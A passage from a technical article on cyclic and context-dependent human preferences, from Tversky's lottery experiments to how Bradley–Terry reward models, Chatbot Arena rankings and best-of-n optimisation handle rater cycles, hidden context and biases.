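The cycles depended on the spacing of the lotteries. Tversky gave the pretest to another 36 students, and 13 of them showed the cyclic pattern with these five lotteries. Only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight when he shrank the gaps between the prizes. His experiment shows that some people choose in cycles when the options are spaced to produce them, but not how often cycles occur among ordinary options.

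In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky used a pretest to select 15 of 36 students, and designed the profiles around the difference in ability that each student seemed to disregard. About 31% of their choices among three applicants formed a cycle, compared with the 20% expected from random variation around a ranking. One student, on seeing his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake, which fits the bias view. When Tversky explained the threshold rule, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices", which fits the signal view.

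### Rankings that change from day to day

Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity: if a person chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. A person with one fixed ranking who makes random errors less than half the time on any pair will meet this condition, so a clear violation rules out that explanation. It doesn't show that the person ever preferred A to B, B to C and C to A all at once.

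Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, explain why with a story about a doctoral student. He meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her two places to meet. She chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, but she always picks the place nearer to the room where she teaches that day:

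| Day | Places from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | alumni centre, library, coffee shop |
| Wednesday | library, coffee shop, alumni centre |
| Friday | coffee shop, alumni centre, library |

She has a clear ranking every day, and only the total across days is cyclic. If the rows are three voters instead of three days, the table is an example of Condorcet's paradox, and each place beats the next by two votes to one. Pooled votes, such as those on Chatbot Arena, therefore can't show that anyone's own preferences are cyclic.

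Regenwetter and colleagues recommend a test that shifting rankings pass. In any ranking of A, B and C, at most two of the preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can hold. Averaged over many occasions, the rates of these three choices can therefore add up to at most 2. The condition is known as the triangle inequality, and its usual form is

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The converse also holds if there are at most five options and people must always pick one of the two shown. If every set of three options satisfies the inequality in every order, then some mixture of rankings reproduces all the rates.

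The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies the triangle inequality even though she violates weak stochastic transitivity. A colleague chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90%, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70%. His majority choices follow a ranking, so he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But he chooses the coffee shop over the alumni centre 30% of the time, so his rates add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1. This violates the triangle inequality, so no mixture of rankings can produce his rates.

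In the three-answer example, the win rates of 70%, 70% and 60% also add up to exactly 2. The ten raters in the first section produced these rates with three different rankings. A single rater could produce the same rates by switching among those rankings in the same proportions, perhaps because their priorities change from day to day. That rater would never have a cyclic preference.

### The dispute over Tversky's data

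Tversky found that five of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and after correcting this they found only one significant violation. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues repeated the test with more accurate methods and found three.

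The triangle inequality is harder to reject with the same data. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight students had rates outside the permitted range, but only one of these violations was clearly larger than chance would explain. The student who chose a over e only 15% of the time broke six of the inequalities, but chance would produce a mismatch that large about a third of the time.

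They also ran a new study with 18 students they had not selected in advance. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five lotteries: Tversky's with prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal average payouts, and a set with prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Only one student significantly violated the triangle inequality, in two of the three sets. Chance could produce two or three such results in 54 tests. The test was reasonably sensitive, since it rejected about 77% of datasets simulated from choice rates that no mixture of rankings allows.

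Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects to judging it from choice rates alone. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 of 100 sessions, and reverses all three choices in the other 34. Their rates are almost the same as the adviser's and satisfy the triangle inequality, yet their choices form a cycle in every session. The win rates in the three-answer example are likewise compatible with no cycles, but also with a cycle in as many as 90% of sessions: the usual one in 60%, its reverse in 30%, and the ranking S, D, M in the rest. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know which choices a person made together, and those records no longer exist for Tversky's students.

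Birnbaum also argues that researchers should measure how often people make mistakes. If someone faces the same choice twice in one session and errs with probability e each time, they will contradict themselves with probability

2e(1 − e)

A contradiction rate of 18% therefore implies an error rate of 10%. Error rates matter because choices based on a fixed ranking can violate the triangle inequality when some choices are more error-prone than others. The second adviser, for example, might always rank the alumni centre first and the coffee shop last, but make mistakes 10% of the time in two of the three choices and 30% of the time in the other. In an earlier study with lotteries like Tversky's, 327 people made each choice twice. Birnbaum estimated error rates between 4% and 13%, and found that only about 1% of people had a truly cyclic preference among three of the lotteries.

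The triangle test also assumes that a person's choices are independent. Birnbaum checked this in Regenwetter and colleagues' data by comparing each student's answers across rounds. For 15 of the 18 students, answers tended to agree less when the rounds were further apart. This supports the idea that preferences drift, but it weakens Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test.

### Cycles that repeat

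Lotteries of another design have produced stronger evidence of cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) gave 100 people sets of three lotteries, including these:

| Lottery | Three equally likely prizes |
|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 |

If each lottery has its own draw, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Butler and Pogrebna predicted that people would pick the lottery more likely to pay more in each pair, and so choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

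*Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) shows that people tended to cycle in the opposite direction. Twenty-six of the 100 people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z in both of two rounds, while nobody repeated the predicted cycle. If everyone had chosen at random, one or two people would have repeated any given pattern. Allowing for errors, Birnbaum estimates that 51% truly had this cyclic preference, although his model fitted the data for these lotteries poorly. It fitted better for two similar sets of lotteries, with estimates of 34% and 38%. The average estimate across all eleven sets was 18%.

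Between the rounds, people ranked the three lotteries in each set, which forced them to give a transitive order. The number who showed the common cycle for X, Y and Z then fell from 59 to 39. Ranking may have led some people to reconsider, but everyone did the ranking, so practice could also explain the drop.

Ranyard and colleagues returned to Tversky's lotteries and combined his data with four replications, covering 116 people in all. They compared the threshold rule with a model in which people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances, and the balance shifts as the lotteries get further apart. For the student described above, the log-odds of choosing the larger prize are

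2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps between the lotteries)

The formula closely matches the student's average choice rates:

| Steps apart | Chose the larger prize | Weighing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 63.7% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| 4 | 15.0% | 19.8% |

Under the threshold rule, the rate would stay constant and then drop suddenly at the threshold. The weighing model with cyclic preferences best fitted about 20% of the 116 people, and the threshold rule best fitted under 2%. Both fitted another 8%, with neither clearly better. These results make it harder to dismiss the cycles as a side effect of ignoring small differences, because someone who weighs every difference can still choose in a cycle. Tversky had already proved that when people compare options feature by feature on three or more features, transitivity is guaranteed only if the effect of each difference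 is proportional to its size.

The main result comes from Ranyard and colleagues, who used a pretest or other choices by the same people to predict who would have cyclic majority preferences on Tversky's lotteries. A model with such a cycle fitted best for 19 of the 29 people they expected to cycle, but for only 4 of the 31 they had tested and not expected to cycle. Random errors wouldn't carry over from one set of choices to another like this, so some people seem to have a stable tendency to cycle on these lotteries.

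The two-thirds figure applies only to people selected because they seemed likely to cycle. Among the 90 people with full data, a model with a majority cycle best fitted the choices of 34, or 38%. Some of these models satisfy the triangle inequality, so a mixture of rankings could produce the same choice rates. A separate analysis by Ranyard and colleagues compared the cyclic models directly with the mixture of rankings. It favoured a cyclic model for 41 people, and for 26 of them the model also broke the triangle inequality.

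That analysis and the triangle test can give different results for the same person. The student in the table passes the triangle test, since chance could explain the violations. Yet Ranyard and colleagues' figures imply that the student's choices are roughly 14,000 times more probable under the weighing model than under the mixture of rankings, mainly because the weighing model makes precise predictions while the mixture allows almost any rates that satisfy the inequality. A more specific account of how the student's ranking shifts might reduce that ratio.

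Each test therefore answers a different question:

| Test | What a clear failure rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | One ranking with random errors | Rates that no mixture of rankings can produce |
| Triangle inequality | Any mixture of rankings without errors | Cycles in every session, if some run in reverse |
| Repeated sets of choices with estimated error rates | Transitive preferences that stay fixed between repeats | Cycles too rare to detect |

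In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) combined response times with choice rates to separate preferences from noise. In two datasets, they found that a substantial share of the violations of transitivity reflected cyclic preferences, which no model of transitive preferences with noisy choices could explain.

### What a third option can change

People's choices can also conflict with a fixed ranking when options are added. The attraction effect from the first section is one of three common violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding a third option doesn't change the odds of choosing the first option over the second.

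Suppose buyers are evenly split between car A, which gets 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, and car B, which gets 35 and costs $35,000. The third cars and the market shares below are invented:

| Effect | Third car | Shares of A, B and the third car |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the odds stay even | any | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| Attraction | 34 mpg, $37,000 | 40%, 58%, 2% |
| Compromise | 45 mpg, $45,000 | 30%, 50%, 20% |
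| Similarity | 36 mpg, $36,000 | 50%, 25%, 25% |

In the attraction row, the third car is worse than B in both respects. In the compromise effect, B gains on A because B is now the middle option. In the similarity effect, the third car takes buyers mainly from B, the car it resembles.

All three effects change the odds between A and B, but they don't all conflict with stable preferences. The similarity effect is easy to explain if half of the buyers want a cheap car and half want an efficient one, because a near-copy of B appeals only to buyers who already liked B. A mixture of rankings could also produce the compromise shares, but only if the people whose favorite is the most expensive car prefer the cheapest car to the middle one. No mixture of rankings can produce the attraction shares, because anyone who ranks B first among three cars also ranks it above A, so adding a car can't raise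 B's share above 50%.

*Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three effects reliably changed the relative shares of the original options. The attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected an option's absolute share. The evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives is therefore stronger than the evidence against stable rankings.

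### When the attraction effect disappears

The attraction effect also depends on how people see the options. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, had 507 people choose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Some people also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507, which is worse than the second bet in both respects. The table shows how many chose the second bet:

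| How people saw the chances | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| As numbers | 14% | 28% |
| As the shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |

When the chances were shown as numbers, adding the decoy doubled the second bet's share, which no mixture of fixed rankings allows. The decoy had almost no effect when the chances were shown as wheels. Without a decoy, switching from numbers to wheels raised the share from 14% to 24%, nearly as much as the decoy did with numbers. The pattern held in a repeat with smaller prizes, where the decoy raised the share from 21% to 37% with numbers and from 34% to 35% with wheels.

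Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 studies with options that people could see, taste or read about, such as photographs of hotel rooms, fruit drinks and film descriptions. None showed an attraction effect, and some results went the other way, which the researchers call a repulsion effect. When a diluted grape drink was added to a choice between normal grape and cherry drinks, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though chance could plausibly explain that drop.

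Numbers may matter because they let people compare rates of exchange. Suppose the third car gets 36 miles per gallon and costs $42,000. Moving from A to B costs $1,000 per extra mile per gallon, while moving from B to the third car costs $7,000 per extra mile per gallon, so B looks like a bargain. A buyer who judges fuel use from a description can't make this calculation.

Later work supports part of this account but disputes its distinction between numbers and pictures. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes the attraction effect as frequent with numbers, usually weaker with pictures, and sometimes reversed. *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* argues that the distinction is superficial and that the relationship between the options' attributes explains choices better. Rath and colleagues' experiments with drawn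 shapes are consistent with this view.

### Ranking several AI answers at once

These effects could influence AI training when raters see more than two answers. A developer can save time by having a rater rank four answers and splitting the ranking into six pairs. But a ranking can't contain a cycle, so each rater's data will look transitive even if their preferences aren't. People also made fewer cyclic choices after ranking Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, which suggests that ranking may change how people choose later, not just how they report their preferences.

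The similarity effect matters most when raters pick only the best answer. Suppose half of them prefer a short answer and half a detailed one. If the developer adds a near-copy of the detailed answer, the first choices might split 50%, 25% and 25%. The standard model, fitted to those choices, gives the short answer a reward ln 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than either detailed one. It therefore predicts that the short answer would win a direct comparison with either one 67% of the time, although only half of the raters prefer it. Near-copies are common when a developer samples several answers from the same model. Full rankings avoid this error because half of the raters still place both detailed answers above the short one.

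An attraction effect would distort full rankings too. If the rater sees S, D and a copy of D with a second slip, D may look better by contrast and move above S. The studies with films and drinks suggest this effect is probably small for ordinary text. It could be larger if the interface shows numerical scores for each answer, such as 8 for accuracy and 6 for clarity, because people could then compare the answers as they compare numerical bets.

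A developer can measure such effects by randomly assigning raters to see S and D either alone or with a third answer. If raters rank S above D at different rates in the two groups, the third answer has changed their preferences. Training on the pairs without recording what else was on the screen would then mix two sets of preferences.

### The three answers in repeated sessions

The evidence is compatible with a looser version of the noise view, in which a person's ranking is transitive at any moment but changes over time. This view accounts for most people's choices between lotteries, but it differs from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer one fixed reward. If something observable explains the change, like the adviser's teaching timetable, recording it helps a developer more than averaging over it. A developer who knew the day could predict all of the adviser's choices, while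 a general preference model trained on her overall rates would be wrong a third of the time.

The signal view gains support from the minority of people who repeat the same cycle, though mostly on options that researchers designed to produce one. To find out whether the rater of S, D and M belongs to that minority, a developer could collect all three comparisons in each of many sessions and count how often they form the usual cycle:

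| What the rater's preferences are like | Sessions with S over D, D over M and M over S |
|---|---|
| A ranking that changes only between sessions, with no errors | 0% |
| A ranking that changes at random before every choice | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 29% |
| A fixed cycle with independent errors in 30%, 30% and 40% of choices | 29% |
| A cycle in as many sessions as the win rates allow | 60% |

A result near zero would favour shifting rankings, and one well above 29% would favour the signal view. At 29%, the developer couldn't tell a fixed cycle with many errors from a ranking that changes before every choice, and would need to repeat comparisons within a session. Putting the repeats close together should reduce a rater's contradictions if their ranking drifts, but wouldn't if they have a fixed cycle.

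## What a fitted reward keeps and what it loses

A fitted Bradley–Terry model gives each answer one score, whether raters change their ranking from day to day or repeat the same cycle. The fit averages away contradictions that no set of scores can express, such as a cycle. But if a bias helps an answer by the same amount against every other answer, the reward includes all of that bias. This is harder to notice than a cycle because the biased reward can fit the votes perfectly.

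### Testing for loops

As the first section explained, scores can reproduce a set of win rates exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. Xing proves that this condition is enough by constructing the scores. He gives one answer a score of zero, then scores each other answer by following a chain of comparisons from it to the first one and adding up the log-odds along the way. If two chains from the same answer gave different totals, going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a sum other than zero. So if every loop sums to zero, each answer gets only one score.

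If raters have compared every pair of answers, the developer only needs to check loops of three for consistency. If some pairs are missing, that check isn't enough. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) gives an example in which every loop of three is consistent but six answers form a cycle.

When the test fails, the log-odds can be split into a part that fits a set of scores and a cyclic part. In the three-answer example, the scores calculated earlier were 0.15 for S, 0 for D and −0.15 for M, with a cyclic term of 0.70 in favour of S over D, D over M and M over S. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the total for the log-odds. That total is 1.60, of which 0.13 comes from the scores and 1.47, or 92%, from the cyclic part.

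Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* shows how large the cyclic component must be before the majorities among three options form a cycle. Suppose neighbours in the ranking are g apart and the cyclic term is c. The top option then beats the bottom one by 2g − c, so the majorities form a cycle only if c exceeds 2g. In the three-answer example, c is 0.70 and 2g is 0.29, so the majorities do form a cycle.

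### Fitting the three answers

The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted total wins for each answer match the observed total. Suppose the rater judged each pair 100 times, and S won 70 comparisons against D and 40 against M. In total, S won 110, D won 100, and M won 90. The scores that give these totals put S 0.13 above D and D 0.13 above M.

| Pair | Rater's choices | Fitted model |
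|---|---|---|
| S over D | 70% | 53% |
| D over M | 70% | 53% |
| S over M | 40% | 57% |

The model is wrong by 17 points on every pair, but the errors cancel for each answer. For example, it predicts 17 too few wins for S against D and 17 too many against M. The fitted scores don't show the cycle and differ only slightly, with S highest. A developer who saw only these scores would conclude that the answers were almost equally good, although the rater clearly preferred one answer in two of the three pairs and mildly preferred one in the third.

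The fitted gaps of 0.13 are slightly smaller than the 0.15 from the split. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, explain that fitting the model finds the closest win rates, not the closest log-odds. The fit therefore doesn't recover the score part exactly, even with equal numbers of comparisons, but the difference is small when win rates are near 50%.

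### Which opponents an answer meets

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that matching total wins makes the fitted reward rank answers by their average win rate. The proof assumes that the developer draws both answers in each comparison at random from the same source, has unlimited judgments and lets each answer have any reward. At the minimum of the loss, each answer's actual average win rate then equals the average that the model predicts for it. Because all answers face the same mix of opponents, an answer with a higher predicted average must have a higher reward.

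Voting theorists call this average the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation also ranks answers this way. Both results describe an ideal case. A real reward model is trained on few comparisons, so it has to score most answers by the features they share with other answers.

An average win rate depends on the opponents, so the reward depends on which pairs the developer collects. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true win rates, with each pair weighted by how often raters compare it. In the three-answer example, giving more weight to M and S first flattens the ranking and then reverses it:

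| Comparisons of M and S for each comparison of S and D, or of D and M | S's lead over D, and D's over M | Predicted rate of S over M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | −0.09 | 46% |
| 10 | −0.15 | 42% |

A developer could reach the turning point by accident. If a language model writes S 40% of the time, M 40% and D 20%, and the developer compares random pairs of its answers, M is compared with S twice as often as either is compared with D. These answer proportions match the equilibrium mixture from the section on the signal view. Every answer wins half of its comparisons against that mixture, so the fit ranks none above another.

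Near-copies of an answer have a similar effect, because each one counts as another opponent. The next table shows average win rates when the set includes an exact copy of one answer and raters compare all pairs equally often.

| Extra copy | S | D | M | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 50% | 45% | S, D, M |
| S | 53% | 43% | 50% | S, M, D |
| D | 60% | 50% | 40% | S, D, M |
| M | 50% | 57% | 47% | D, S, M |

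Adding a second copy of M puts D first, even though the rater's preferences haven't changed, because D usually beats M and is now compared with both copies. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the standard fit is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. It also proposes a version that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others.

### Right majorities and a wrong ranking

The dependence on opponents can cause errors even when no majority is mistaken. Xing gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters favour the better answer in every pair, but they notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the other differences. This could happen if B and C make the same argument and C's mistake stands out next to B, while A takes a different approach. The table uses one of the settings for which Xing reports that the exact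 fit gets the order wrong, with equal numbers of comparisons:

| Pair | True gap | Raters' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 88% | 75% |

The fit ranks B above A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 64% because it beats C so easily. More votes of the same kind would only make the developer more certain of the wrong order. The loop test does reveal a problem here, because the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2 instead of zero.

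Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting would correct this ranking. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this, and the fit then ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win (the Copeland rule). A wins two contests, B one and C none. But the rule discards the size of each majority, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win. It also leaves S, D and M tied, because each wins one contest.

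### What the reward model isn't told

In these examples, something influenced the raters' choices but didn't reach the reward model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It includes who the rater is, which criterion they have in mind, the day of the week and momentary lapses. They prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward averages over hidden context by Borda count.

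The elicitation mode can also be hidden context. Suppose raters favour D over S 70% of the time when they rate the two separately, but favour S 70% of the time when they compare them side by side. If a developer turns the ratings into comparisons and mixes equal amounts of both, the result is an even split, and the reward model learns that S and D are equally good. If the data comes from only one mode, the model learns the preference raters show in that mode.

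Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted reward normally ranks answers by their average utility when the effect of hidden context on utility varies in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. The ranking can go wrong when some people care much more than others. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly have high incomes. Most of them would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant inconveniences 80% of users by one unit and benefits the other 20% by ten units. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 1.2 units but wins only 20% of comparisons, so training discourages it.

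Ratings can preserve this kind of difference. If people could report their utilities directly, a model fitted to the reports by least squares would learn the average. Among the ten raters in the first section, D gets the higher average rating but S wins seven comparisons out of ten, so rewards fitted to the two kinds of data would rank D and S in opposite orders. No method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, because a comparison doesn't show how much the rater cares. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and that critics see this as a preference for bland ones.

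Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on Anthropic's data, in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They gave the models prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful reply.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
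|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model had no information about which instruction the rater had followed, and its results fell between those of the other two models. It had learned an average of two criteria that conflict on exactly these prompts, so a developer could misread the 25.1% as a failure to learn about harm.

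The researchers also trained models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. From a drop like this, a developer can tell that the data may be missing something important, even if nobody recorded what it was.

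### A bonus that leaves no trace

As the section on the bias view noted, a fixed bonus for certain answers can enter the reward without spoiling the fit, provided that raters pay equal attention to all pairs. Xing proves that the loop test can't detect such a bonus. Suppose the true rewards of S, D and M are 1, 0.5 and 0, and that raters give D a bonus of 1 because detail impresses them. D then beats S by 0.5 and M by 1.5, while S beats M by 1. Around the loop from S to D to M and back to S, the log-odds are

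−0.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 0

The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes perfectly and ranks D first. Changing the mix of pairs makes no difference, because the same scores fit every pair. The developer could find the bonus only with evidence from outside the votes, such as a fact check.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such biases in a public dataset and in four reward models trained on it. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer used lists or similar structure, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Structured answers may be better in other ways, so these figures don't show that raters chose them for the structure.

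To separate the features, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time and keep the rest the same. They then compared the reward models' choices with the majority choice of three people on 100 pairs per feature. For structure, the models' choices mostly matched the human majority's, and both favored the structured versions. For jargon and for vague claims, the models' choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features, which also included length and flattery, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12 on average) but positively with a strong reward model's preference (+0.36).

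Part of this amplification arises because a reward model always ranks the higher-scoring answer first, so even a slight majority among raters can become a uniform preference. A 65.5% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. If two answers differ only in structure, a model that has learned this gap scores the structured one higher every time, although a third of the votes went the other way. This effect can't explain the results for jargon and vagueness, where the models often favoured versions that people rejected. Those results suggest that the models had learned to treat a feature as a sign of quality and did so even where it wasn't one.

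### Framing effects in reward models

A reward model receives the user's prompt but not the question the developer asked the raters. It can therefore score the same answer differently when the prompt's wording changes, while still giving each prompt-answer pair a single score.

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this in ten public reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked for the best thing ever in one word and had each model score every possible answer in its vocabulary of at least 128,000 words and word fragments, then did the same for the worst thing ever. They used published lists that grade words as positive or negative to measure how strongly the scores responded to a word's tone. Nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones when the prompt asked for the best thing. The pattern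 reversed on average when it asked for the worst, though only five models individually showed the reversal.

Christian and colleagues compare this to a human framing effect. If one holiday has great attractions and serious drawbacks and another has few of either, people asked which they prefer tend to pick the first, and so do people asked which to cancel. They seem to focus on good points when choosing and on bad points when rejecting.

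The parallel is suggestive, but the experiment doesn't show that reward models inherited a preference reversal from their raters. "Best" and "worst" call for different answers, so the scores should change. The uneven sensitivity could also come from the language models on which developers build reward models. As evidence of such carry-over, the same study found that common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones. For the "worst" prompt, this held in eight models even after the researchers allowed for tone. Reward models also rarely judge one-word answers in practice.

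Developers normally ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, which matter for preventing harm. Asking some raters to reject an answer instead of choosing one would test this directly.

### How cyclic are real votes?

How much cycles harm a fitted reward depends on how large the cyclic component is in real data. Xing measured it in votes from Chatbot Arena, starting from 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing left out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining comparisons. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models.

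The cyclic share of the squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes, was 4.2%. Some of that is chance, since even when votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, their observed log-odds will not sum to exactly zero around every loop. Xing simulated 2,000 datasets from the fitted model with the same number of votes per pair. Their average cyclic share was 2.5%, and about 0.8% had a share as high as the real one. The votes thus contain a small cyclic component that no set of scores can express.

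After allowing for chance, the best scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, out of a possible one bit. Near an even split, this makes predicted win rates wrong by about two percentage points. The fit for S, D and M loses 0.08 bits, about sixty times as much, and its predicted win rates are wrong by 17 points.

The result is also somewhat fragile. It remains statistically significant when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 or 200, but falls just short of significance when ties count as half a win for each side. The estimated excess was largest for programming questions and absent for mathematics, but there were too few votes to establish a difference between subjects.

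Xing's attention model could explain the cyclic component, but so could disagreement among users or differences between prompts, because the data pool many users and prompts. Pooling can also hide cycles, since a cycle in users' preferences among three models on one kind of question can cancel the reverse cycle on another. The platform also decided which models to compare.

A larger study found a pattern that limited attention doesn't predict. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and compared results between related models with the Bradley–Terry predictions. If users have trouble telling similar models apart, their votes should be closer to even than predicted. Instead, leaving out ties, they were more one-sided:

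| Relationship between the models | Actual log-odds relative to the prediction |
|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 times |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 times |
| Different generations from the same company | 1.12 times |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter one in 64.7% of the decisive votes between the two, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. Users also called more ties between related models. One explanation is that users choose between nearly identical answers based on the few details that differ, while personal taste plays a larger part when the answers have little in common.

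These errors hardly affect the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for them, no model moved more than three places and no two related models swapped places, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. General preference models, which can represent cycles, barely improved predictions of held-out votes and did worse than Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs of models. One score per model therefore loses very little for a leaderboard. It is less reliable for measuring how much a new version improves on the old one, and Bakshi and colleagues recommend comparing the two directly.

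A reward model scores individual answers to a prompt, not a chatbot's overall performance. Developers often train it on pairs of answers from the same language model, which are likely to be near-copies. If the Arena pattern holds for these pairs, the usual fit would misjudge how far apart the answers are. Bakshi and colleagues found some sign of this in human judgments of summaries. Pairs from the same model had log-odds 1.17 times as large as predicted, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion of the data alone. A direct test for cycles would need many judgments of every pair among several answers to the same prompt. The standard pipeline doesn't collect these, so the low cyclic share in Chatbot Arena is only weak evidence that cycles are rare in reward models' training data.

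## What happens when a model is optimised against the reward

Optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large change in what a model produces. In the three-answer example, the fitted reward puts S only 0.13 above D, and D 0.13 above M. Suppose a model writes each answer a third of the time. Best-of-16 returns S whenever at least one of the sixteen draws is S, which happens 99.8% of the time. Yet the rater usually prefers M to S. If the developer had built the training pairs from ratings, and D had the highest rating, best-of-16 would return D, with its slip, just as often.

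Training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model is gentler because it responds to the size of the reward gap between answers. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / penalty strength). With a penalty strength of 0.1, the model would write S 74% of the time, D 20% and M 6%.

### Selecting for quality and bias together

A simple model shows how much bias comes along with quality. Let the reward be the sum of an answer's quality and a bias, such as a bonus for length. Quality and bias are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The reward's standard deviation is then √(1 + 0.25) = 1.118, and its correlation with quality is 1/1.118 = 0.894. For two random answers, the chance that the reward puts the worse one first is

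arccos(0.894) / π = 14.8%

so the bias overturns about 15% of pairs.

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each part of the reward rises, in its own standard deviations, by 1.77 times its correlation with the reward. Quality rises by 0.894 × 1.77 = 1.58 standard deviations, and the biased feature rises by 0.447 × 1.77 = 0.79.

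| Answers drawn | Gain in quality | Gain in the biased feature | Gain in quality with an unbiased reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

Both gains grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n, and the gain in quality is always twice the gain in bias. The developer loses only about a tenth of the possible improvement in quality. But users will notice the bias, since about 80% of the best-of-16 answers have more of the feature than the starting model's average answer. Training with a drift penalty produces the same two-to-one ratio, and a weaker penalty increases both gains.

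### When quality and bias conflict

The outcome changes when better answers tend to have less of the biased feature. The next table shows best-of-16 results under different assumptions, with gains again in standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of the bias | Correlation with quality | Gain in quality | Gain in the biased feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.53 | 0 |
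| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.53 |
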